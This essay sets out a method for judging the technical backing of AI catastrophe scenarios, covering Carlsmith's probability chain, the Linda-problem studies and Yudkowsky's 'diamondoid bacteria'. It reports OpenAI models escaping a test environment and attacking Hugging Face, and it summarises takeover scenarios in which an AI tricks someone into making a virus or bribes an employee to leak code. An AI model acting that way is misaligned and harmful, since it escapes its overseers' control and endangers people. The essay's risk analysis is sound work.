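# How to judge whether a catastrophic-risk scenario has technical backing when most of its authors are not specialists

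## The problem: claims that few people can check

An old argument among AI researchers reached the general public in September 2026. They disagree about whether advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from people. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. In a thread on X, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes at length, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten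 years. Two days later Coxon's post had over 150 million views.

Both men were talking about future systems. Hubinger said the risk from present models is low, according to The Journal's *Researcher quits leading AI company over fears technology could ‘kill us all’*. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at nearly everything, and expects it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now. Little of this was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same.

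More people than before wanted to know the details. In a story that Scripps News carried, CNN asked how, exactly, software would kill 8.3 billion people in a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes a post in which Coxon himself wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's warning was vague and came without proof.

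Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, told CNN that a much smarter AI could trick someone into building and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, suggested that an AI might make its own organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this would more likely fail, and compared it to building with Lego without the instructions. A reader who has never worked in a virology laboratory has no obvious way to choose between these confident claims.

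### No profession covers the whole route

Larsen's suggestion depends on claims from several fields. An AI system has to become far more capable than today's and end up with an aim that killing people would serve, which is a matter for machine learning. It has to deceive a laboratory worker without suppliers, colleagues or the police noticing, which experts on fraud and biosecurity would have to judge. The design has to work as a living virus (virology), someone has to produce and disperse it (a separate engineering problem), and it has to spread faster than quarantines and vaccines can contain it (epidemiology). If the AI is to survive, its data centres have to keep running after the people who staffed the power stations are dead, which is a question about robots, energy and economics. If the scenario used a nuclear war instead of a virus, judging it would require experts on military command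 and climate scientists who can estimate what the smoke would do to harvests.

A catastrophic-risk scenario usually spans several fields, so whoever writes one is an outsider for most of it, however good they are at their own part. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told CNN that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. *Doomsday tech* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News, has a typical example, in which a computer science professor says that AI could get people to start a nuclear war by hacking early-warning systems. Hacking is close to the professor's subject, but how officers would respond to a false warning is a question for people who have studied or run nuclear command. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, did study the nuclear route. According to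 the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards in command systems, but that this could change if militaries put AI into the chain of decision.

Sceptics are in the same position and deserve the same questions. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, dismissed the doomsday scenarios as "sci-fi". His work qualifies him to judge whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, but gives him little standing on pandemics. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, assessed five scenarios in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, including questions of virology, nuclear stockpiles and planning law. He calls it a rule of biology that viruses which spread easily are typically less fatal. Smallpox, which spread well and killed around three in ten of the people who caught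 it, does not fit that rule well. He also puts the Black Death in the thirteenth century, a hundred years too early. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it is the kind to expect from someone writing outside his field, and readers rarely look for such errors in an article that reassures them.

Walsh and Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, draw opposite conclusions from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges even though they had no connection to the internet. Khlaaf told CNN that someone had to bring the worm in on a USB drive, so isolation makes an AI's task hard. Walsh sees the same episode as a reason to doubt the assurance that isolated systems are safe. Centrifuges enrich uranium and don't launch weapons, so a specialist in nuclear command might well consider Stuxnet weak evidence for either view.

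Some people cover more than one field. Xing holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, so he is unusually well qualified to judge claims about the virus. But part of his case is that regulators and police already control the supply chains for chemical weapons, and neither doctorate covers that. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that agents built on language models cannot become superintelligent on their own. He is a computer scientist, so that claim is within his field, and it bears on the first step of nearly every scenario. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that people have assumed the makers of a technology must know best about it. He has a point, but being outside the industry doesn't give anyone expertise in virology either.

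### Scenario, forecast and risk estimate

People in this debate often argue past each other because they are defending different kinds of claim. Climate researchers faced this problem earlier and have settled definitions. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached. A forecast gives the outcome its makers consider most likely. The IPCC's fifth assessment covered 900 scenarios for cutting emissions, according to its *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*, and nobody expected all of them to happen. In the AI debate, a scenario may come with a probability, but the description and the probability are still separate claims.

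A risk estimate is a number for how likely a bad outcome is, sometimes together with how large the loss would be. Hubinger's 10 percent is one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that it is a personal estimate, not a measurement. It has no steps to check, and a virologist cannot assess it because it contains nothing about viruses. *AI 2027* is a scenario, so experts can go through it line by line. Larsen, who worked on it, also makes forecasts. He told CNN that superintelligence is going to happen unless people deliberately stop it.

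*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one set of teams write detailed catastrophic scenarios (the example is a car bomb containing radioactive caesium in Atlanta), that insurers and risk analysts estimate the probabilities and losses, and that each group then revise its work in response to the other's. Scenarios are useful alongside the estimates because they at least include points where someone could intervene. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a decision-maker who hears only that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance.

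Because of this distinction, refuting a scenario may not change a probability estimate. If Xing is right that the virus route fails, Larsen's scenario is undermined, but Hubinger's 10 percent may stay the same, since it could rest on other routes or on no particular route. Likewise, finding *AI 2027* convincing as a story gives a reader no reason to believe 10 percent rather than 1 or 50.

### Three outcomes, and why the smaller does not prove the larger

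"Doom" is a loose word. Some people mean by it that everyone dies, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which leaves a lot of room inside the brackets. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes, and their definitions are worth adopting:

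- Extinction: no living human remains.
- Irreversible collapse of civilisation: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent loss of control (their term is disempowerment): humanity has no meaningful influence over its long-term future and no realistic way to get it back, even if people are alive and well off.

These three differ in kind, not only in degree. People could gradually lose control without anyone dying, by handing over one decision after another. A pandemic could kill most of humanity and leave the survivors in charge of what remained. Two of the definitions also require, explicitly or in effect, that the outcome be permanent, which is a separate claim. For example, showing that an AI could bring down the power grid does not show that nobody could ever restore it.

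Scenarios that share a label can differ greatly in severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects twelve concrete scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. In one, an AI balances the electricity grid by imposing widespread blackouts. In another, an AI has bioweapons made and released, which throws the world into chaos. To estimate the cost, the playbook assumes a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. A third scenario ends in human extinction. COVID-19 killed less than 1 percent of humanity. Even a disease that killed 99.9 percent would leave more than eight million people alive, and anyone who claims that a scenario ends in extinction has to explain what happens to them.

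Evidence for the milder steps in a scenario does not by itself support the more severe ones. In July 2026 OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. This is strong evidence for an early step in many scenarios, that AI agents will sometimes break out and attack systems nobody told them to attack. It is no evidence about viruses, or about whether people could regain control afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that each transition in a pathway needs its own argument. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that September, treats loss of control and mass death as separate claims in a short statement in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment,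 but he says only that most people *could* then die, not that everyone would.

### Technical backing

From here on, "technical backing" means known processes, quantities, experiments or checked calculations that support a scenario's steps and that specialists can examine. A specialist is someone who does research or engineering in the field a step belongs to. Xing asked for something similar when he told CNN that policy needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

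Much of what impressed people in September falls outside the definition. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is a decent reason to think he is sincere, whatever commercial interests his former employer may have in such warnings, but it is not evidence that a virus could reach everyone.

Soares would object that a self-improving AI would find methods beyond human imagination, so the particular route hardly matters. This has some force, since a beginner can safely predict losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to name a single move. But that prediction rests on a long record of beginners losing to grandmasters, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. His argument therefore depends mainly on whether systems will become that capable and whether their aims will conflict with human survival.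 Machine learning researchers can examine both. The argument doesn't specify how the AI would kill people, so that step has no technical backing, even if the conclusion turns out to be correct.

A scenario can have strong technical backing and a low probability, or the reverse. If specialists have worked out in detail how each of a scenario's six necessary steps could happen, its backing is excellent. But if they give each step an even chance once the earlier ones have occurred, the chance of the whole sequence is one in 64, under 2 percent. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) illustrates the reverse. Published 24 years before the discovery of nuclear fission, it describes aircraft dropping atomic bombs on cities. The bombs go on exploding for days, by a process that does not exist. A physicist in 1914 would have been right to call the mechanism unsupported, but wrong to conclude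 that cities were safe from atomic bombs.

An assessment sheet keeps track of a scenario's technical backing. It is a table with one row per step, recording the claim, the field that can judge it, a grade from 0 (the author only asserts it) to 4 (independent specialists have checked a demonstration), who has checked it, and what would change the grade. Here are three rows for the virus route that Larsen sketched to CNN. The second row draws on Walsh, who reports that a Stanford team used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, which a mail-order laboratory then made.

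| Claim | Field | Grade | Who has checked it | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tricks someone into building a virus | Fraud, biosecurity | 1 | Nobody Larsen names | Trials of whether models can mislead trained laboratory staff |
| A laboratory can make a virus that an AI designed | Virology | 3 | The Stanford team | A repeat by an independent laboratory |
| The virus kills every human | Epidemiology | 0 | Nobody; Walsh argues against it | A worked model of spread that includes isolated populations |

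To fill in such a sheet, an outsider first writes the scenario out as steps and checks whether each step has a specific mechanism or only vivid detail. Next, they check whether the mechanisms together lead to the outcome the author claims, especially if that outcome is extinction. They then work out whose expertise is relevant to each step and look for what those people have said. Only then do they consider endorsements, surveys and probability estimates.

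## Writing the scenario out as steps

A scenario usually reaches its readers as a story, and stories are hard to check because the few claims that matter sit among many that don't. The outsider's first job is to rewrite the story as a numbered chain. Six headings are enough for nearly any scenario of this kind:

1. Starting conditions: what the world is like when the trouble begins.
2. Capability: what AI systems can do by then that they can't do now.
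3. Access to the physical world: how they come to affect it, through robots, laboratories, weapons or people who follow their advice.
4. Spread: how harm in one place becomes harm everywhere.
5. Failure of human response: why nobody stops it.
6. Final outcome: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of control.

Each step gets the name of the field that can judge it and a note on whether the outcome depends on it. If the outcome still follows with the step crossed out, it doesn't depend on that step. A step that needs two kinds of specialist is usually two steps and should become two rows.

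Authors often write least under the fifth heading. Sienicki and Sienicki address this with what they call a pathway-and-barrier approach. Their model chain runs from dangerous AI activity to real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, the failure of preservation or recovery, and only then the permanent outcome. At each transition, the analyst looks for the mechanism that would drive it and the barrier that would normally stop it, such as backup systems, emergency services or alternative suppliers. Sienicki and Sienicki draw a separate chain for gradual loss of control, which needs no disaster.

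### A worked example: the end of farming

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote the five short scenarios in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer the question "But how?", which they say keeps coming up in AI policy debates. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. They use "omnicide" to mean an event that kills all or almost all humans, and they sort such events by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, whether it was states, institutions, individuals or an AI. They present the scenarios as possibilities to avoid, without attaching probabilities, and hope that publishing them will build public support for preventive measures.

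Nobody intends deaths in the first scenario. By 2026 language models handle business correspondence in many sectors. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and people make friends with them. More and more jurisdictions give certain robots the same legal rights as humans, and AI systems that started out as politicians' advisers run for office. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon outdo people at almost every remaining job. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of the electorate. Land then earns more under solar panels than under crops. Food runs short, and the machines kill the people who rebel. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining humans have died, mainly of hunger.

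The first columns of the assessment sheet look like this. Grades have to wait until the mechanism behind each row is clear.

| Step | Claim | Field that can judge it | Does the outcome depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting conditions | Companies hand work to AI wherever it is cheaper, and governments let them | Labour economics | Yes |
| 2. Capability | Robots and AI systems outdo people at almost all paid work | Machine learning, robotics | Yes |
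| 3. Access | Robots become cheap enough to be everywhere | Manufacturing | Yes |
| 4. Access | People befriend robots and come to think them sentient | Psychology | No; robots could win rights for other reasons |
| 5. Access | Robots gain the right to earn for themselves and hold office | Law | Yes; otherwise their human owners keep the income |
| 6. Spread | Almost everywhere, land earns more under solar panels than under crops | Agricultural economics | Yes |
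| 7. Failure of response | People lack the votes and the money to save farming | Political science | Yes |
| 8. Failure of response | Machines defeat the people who rebel | Military studies | Yes |
| 9. Final outcome | Most remaining people die of hunger or pollution | Nutrition, toxicology | It is the outcome |

The steps leave out much of the story, including the customers who get upset when a human answers their query. They also leave out the dates, since the chain works just as well if the robots arrive in 2045. Critch's field covers part of row 2, and neither author's field covers the rest of the table.

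The rows also show where the scenario lacks detail. Most of the text is about robots, rights and politics, and farming gets one short paragraph, although row 6 causes all the starvation. Row 6 depends on how much electricity the machines use. Solar panels on roughly 2 percent of the world's cropland would generate about as much electricity as the world now uses, so the machines would need something like forty or fifty times that much before panels covered all the cropland. They would also have to choose good farmland over desert.

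One barrier to row 6 is that scarcity raises food prices, which makes farming profitable again unless the people who need food have no money. Row 6 therefore works only if rows 2 and 5 have already taken away most human income. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, a few people still own robots in places that allow it, and they could pay for food. Their robots also pledge to give their earnings to charity, and a critic could fairly ask why none of that money goes to feeding people. The owners' survival is consistent with a claim that "almost all" humans die, but not with a claim of extinction.

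A reader may accept rows 1 to 7 and reject the rest. But by row 7 people have lost their influence over the economy and politics, and if they cannot regain it, that is already permanent loss of control.

### Multiplying the steps

Once a scenario is written as a chain of steps, readers may want to put a probability on each step and multiply. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written while Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power (science, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

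| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
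| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each number in the middle column is the chance that a premise comes true, assuming all the premises above it have. These probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps influence one another, whereas probabilities that ignore the earlier steps can be multiplied only if the steps are independent. Carlsmith's 65 percent for premise 4 would be far too high if it ignored the earlier premises. He gives it because, if premises 2 and 3 hold, people are probably building systems that are both tempting and unsafe. He gives premise 5 only 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and much more has to go wrong before humanity loses control altogether.

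The result, about 5 percent, is his estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines roughly as an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity. People could survive such an event, so the figure is not the probability of extinction. He regarded the 5 percent as a lower bound, since a power-seeking AI might cause a catastrophe in a way that breaks one of his premises, and he would have added a percentage point or two to account for that.

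In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Small changes to the six numbers are enough to move the product that far. If they were 75, 92, 46, 75, 46 and 95 percent, none more than 12 points above the original, the product would be 10.4 percent. When Carlsmith put in low and high values for every premise, the answer ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. The product is uncertain because all six numbers are guesses. The exercise does help two people who disagree about the 5 percent find out which premise they disagree about. Only some of the premises are questions for machine learning researchers.

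### Detail that persuades

Each detail added to a story is one more thing that could be false, so it can't make the story more probable. Readers tend to feel that it does. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 students a description of a woman called Linda that made her sound like a feminist, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers replaced the description with "31-year-old woman", almost everyone answered correctly.

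They found the same mistake among forecasters. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average answer was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the chance that the Russians would invade Poland and that relations would then break down completely. That event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet the average answer was 0.47 percent. The invasion gave people a cause, which made the breakdown easier to believe. Similarly, students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 percent, and the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1 percent.

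Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91 percent ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone, which is impossible. Expert knowledge gave them little protection, so a virologist who reads a vivid story about a virus could make the same error.

In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, an AI that runs a social media service wants the code of a more general system, so it sends a robot with a bag of cash to an impressionable employee of the company that owns the code. The step that matters is the leak. The robot and the cash make the scene easy to picture, but the full scene is less likely than a leak of some kind. Anyone who answers "But how?" has to supply details like these, so a sceptic who demands specifics and then rejects them as far-fetched has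 set a test that no scenario can pass. A fair objection would be that the code is unlikely to leak by any route. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought scenarios were useful for showing that an outcome is feasible, but misleading as the main way to judge how probable it is.

Writing a scenario as numbered steps makes readers look at the parts before judging the whole, which can reduce errors. In one study, 147 students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second question, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. When other students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31 percent. It fell to 11 percent when the questions also asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages.

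### Stages that mislead

Splitting a claim into parts can also make its estimated probability far too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Nate Soares runs, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability because extreme numbers seem rash, and multiplies them. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win, and put his chance of clearing them all at about 2 percent.

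Soares makes this complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If someone gives every step about even odds in order to seem reasonably uncertain, the answer depends mostly on the number of steps. Three steps give 12.5 percent and six give about 1.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them. Carlsmith had already tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also comes to about 5 percent, although he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. Soares gave those three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a total of 77 percent. When he then filled in all six premises, his total dropped eight points to 69 percent, even though he was watching for the effect.

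The underlying mistake is to estimate each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose, for example, there is a 20 percent chance that making AI safe is very hard, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90 percent chance. Otherwise it is fairly easy, and each step has a 40 percent chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true will give every step, taken alone, 50 percent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4). Multiplying the six estimates gives 1.6 percent, but the correct answer is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or 11 percent. If the first five steps have happened, there is a 94 percent chance that safety is very hard, and the sixth step has an 87 percent chance. Multiplying the separate estimates is right only if the assessor would still give each step 50 percent after the earlier ones had happened.

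Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism. He was inclined to think he had treated premises 4 and 5 as too separate, since a world with a trillion dollars of AI damage may already be close to losing control. But he pointed out that some claims do have many parts. Being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, just after winning the lottery, doesn't become likely because someone calls it a single event. He advises looking for the common cause and making it a separate premise. In Silver's case, that would have been whether Trump was a very effective campaigner.

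Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on a series of conditions and treated survival as the default. He reversed this in an example where survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Giving these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent makes the chance of survival 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive without all three, so the list overstates what survival requires. This is the same question as in the last column of the farming table, and it applies to reassuring arguments as much as to alarming ones.

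One sheet therefore can't serve both purposes equally well. Nine narrow rows are better than three broad ones for finding out whom to ask. For estimating a probability, it is safer to merge rows that share a cause, to ask for each number on the assumption that the rows above it have happened, and to calculate the result twice, once with few steps and once with many. If the two answers are far apart, how the scenario is divided is affecting the result.

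### Several routes to the same outcome

In a chain, every step has to happen, so the probabilities multiply and the total shrinks with each step. When several separate routes lead to the same outcome, only one has to succeed, so the total grows with each route. It equals one minus the chance that every route fails. Critch and Tsimerman's five categories cover every possible omnicide because someone either meant to kill or didn't, but this is a matter of logic and gives no support to any of the five. If, purely for illustration, each had an independent 2 percent chance, the chance of avoiding all five would be 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent, and the total risk would be 9.6 percent. Adding the five gives 10 percent, which is close enough here. Adding is less accurate when the probabilities are larger. Five independent routes at 20 percent each add up to 100 percent, but the correct total is about 67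 percent.

If a specialist showed that the farming route could not work, the total would fall only from 9.6 to 7.8 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that separate pathways may share weaknesses.

Those shared weaknesses can greatly lower the combined probability. Suppose all five routes first require that people have lost the ability to shut AI systems down, which has a 5 percent chance, and that each route then independently has a 40 percent chance. Each route still has a 2 percent chance overall, but the total is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 4.6 percent, about half the earlier figure. Adding more routes that need the same first step could never raise it above 5 percent. So before counting routes, an assessor should check their sheets for rows that appear in all of them.

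Routes to a permanent outcome that don't involve a catastrophe are easy to leave out. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total chance of a permanent outcome into two parts. The first is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to a permanent outcome. The second is the chance of reaching a permanent outcome without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and one in ten leads to a permanent outcome, the first part is 1 percent. If people also have a 2 percent chance of permanently handing over control without a catastrophe, the total is 3 percent, and two thirds of it comes from the second part.

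## Telling a specific mechanism from a detailed story

The rows of the farming table have no grades yet because a step can be graded only when somebody explains how it happens, and authors often give details instead of that explanation. If a human courier replaced the robot in Critch and Tsimerman's story about the leaked code, a specialist would still have the same question to answer. If the mechanism changed, the specialist would have to start again, because different quantities would matter and the question might belong to a different field.

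| Grade | What stands behind the step | Question that gets a step this far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The author asserts it | None |
| 1 | The author names a mechanism | Does the process exist in the technical literature, under this name or another? |
| 2 | Someone has worked the mechanism out with known processes or quantities | Are there rates, energies or amounts, and do they come out in the step's favour? |
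| 3 | Someone has demonstrated key parts | Which parts has anyone shown in a laboratory or in the field? |
| 4 | Independent specialists have checked the demonstration | Who outside the author's circle has repeated or tested it? |

The scale was made for this report, and no journal or scientific body uses it. Two careful people could easily give the same step grades one level apart. If the parts of a step have different grades, the lowest goes on the sheet, or the step becomes two rows. A grade can fall, for example when someone finds a mistake in a calculation. Critics can find flaws in a calculation long before anyone builds anything, so the sheet has a separate column for who has checked each step.

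### Diamondoid bacteria

Probably the best-known account of how AI could kill everyone comes from Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). In it, a superintelligence uses biological molecules to make a first tiny factory, which then builds "diamondoid bacteria". These machines copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air, ride the jet stream around the planet, hide in people's bloodstreams and all strike at the same moment. Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

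titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into the idea. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale and admits to not being an expert on this particular subject. Google Scholar returned nothing for "diamondoid bacteria", and the earliest use that titotal could find anywhere was a tweet from September 2021. Some critics have stopped there and called the phrase ridiculous. But the process behind it has its own literature, under the name of diamondoid mechanosynthesis.

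In ordinary chemistry, reactive molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tip and press it against the exact spot where it should bond. Repeating this would build an object a few atoms at a time. The usual proposed material is diamondoid, which in most of the literature means small, very stiff cages of carbon and hydrogen with atoms arranged as in diamond.

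K. Eric Drexler proposed machines of this kind in the 1980s and worked them out in a doctoral thesis at MIT, which became the book *Nanosystems* (1992). He imagined desktop factories that could make almost anything with atomic precision, including more factories. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he had already warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen, outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust in days.

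Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), thought Drexler's machines were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which they argued about it. Smalley argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit around the site and too sticky to let go.

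Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms in a molecule are bonded to their neighbours, he argued, so a machine only has to position the molecule as a whole, and enzymes work without fingers. Smalley objected that enzymes work only in water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning arms, not enzymes. By his calculations, with suitable reactants, they could carry out millions of steps per second about as reliably as a computer switches. In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but rarely the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a few reactions work this way.

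Drexler was right about the fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. They also disagreed about how many reactions work reliably when a machine controls only the position of the molecules. Drexler had calculations and Smalley had a chemist's experience, but neither could point to a machine that had built anything this way. An outsider with no chemistry could still have recognized that this second question was the one that mattered, and laboratories could at least start to answer it.

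### Numbers for the wrong step

Some later steps in the story do have quantities. Robert Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated how fast runaway machines could turn the living world into copies of themselves in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He estimated that the simplest workable machine would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. If the machines put each part to work as soon as it is finished, their total mass grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 100 seconds. At that rate, the copies descended from one machine would use up all the carbon in living things after about 76 intervals, or a little over two hours.

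Several things would slow this down. Machines released in one place and carried by the wind would take about a month to spread worldwide, but only 40 minutes if someone released them at a million evenly spaced sites. A shortage of sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Freitas stressed the heat limit most. He assumed the machines would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram they processed. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months. Faster machines would produce more heat, and people would notice them sooner.

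Specialists can check all of this, as a grade of 2 requires. But the numbers are about what such machines would do once they exist, so they can't raise the grade for the step of building one.

The heat limit, which is the reassuring part of Freitas's paper, doesn't count against Yudkowsky's scenario, because killing people takes far less material than eating the biosphere. A milligram of machines for each of 8.3 billion people is about eight tonnes. At Freitas's 100 megajoules per kilogram, making them would take as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in a quarter of an hour. Making a million times as many, to allow for machines that never reach anyone, would take about half a day of the world's energy use.

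### What happened in the laboratory

In the early 2000s Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build one of these factories. They planned to place a few carbon atoms on diamond, then assemble complex structures, then run many tips in parallel, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the project's list, including about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, was theoretical or computational.

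titotal goes through one of these articles in detail. The tip is a diamondoid cage in which two germanium atoms hold a pair of carbon atoms. It has to bond the pair to a diamond surface and then pull away, which titotal compares to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and ripping it off afterwards. Lowering the tip is easy, because bonding to the surface releases about 3 electronvolts (a single bond between two carbon atoms is worth about 3.6). Pulling away takes about 5, and nothing makes the carbon stay behind. In fact it is energetically better off leaving with the tip. In the simulations the placement failed four times out of five, and with silicon in place of germanium it failed every time. Two loaded tips that touched would also fuse together. A later paper by the project reported that the germanium tip works every time in a better simulation. titotal found this hard to believe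 but didn't feel able to judge it.

Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had published a detailed critique of the idea in 2004. He told titotal that his team began in 2008 and after ten months had only a few blurry images of a diamond surface. The tip of the microscope's probe keeps getting damaged. On silicon, a researcher can restore it by pressing it gently into the surface, but on diamond they have to move it to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether the carbon went in the right place. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny switch that the probe flips by mechanical force. They never placed a carbon atom on diamond, and titotal found almost nothing on the subject after 2013.

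IBM scientists used a scanning probe to spell out the company's name in xenon atoms in 1990, and another team used one to move selected silicon atoms by mechanical force alone in 2003. But Moriarty said that as of 2023 nobody had used such probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

| Claim | Field | Grade | Who has checked it | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
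| A tip places carbon atoms on diamond where its operator wants them | Surface physics | 2 | Moriarty's team tried, and could not image the surface | An image of atoms that a tip put in place |
| A factory of such tips builds a copy of itself | Chemistry, engineering | 2 at most | Smalley, who rejected it | A longer list of reactions that work by positioning alone |
| The machines live on sunlight and air | Chemistry | 1 | Nobody Yudkowsky names | A worked budget of energy and materials |
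| They hide in everyone's blood and strike together | Immunology, toxicology | 0 | Nobody Yudkowsky names | A named process for hiding and for killing |

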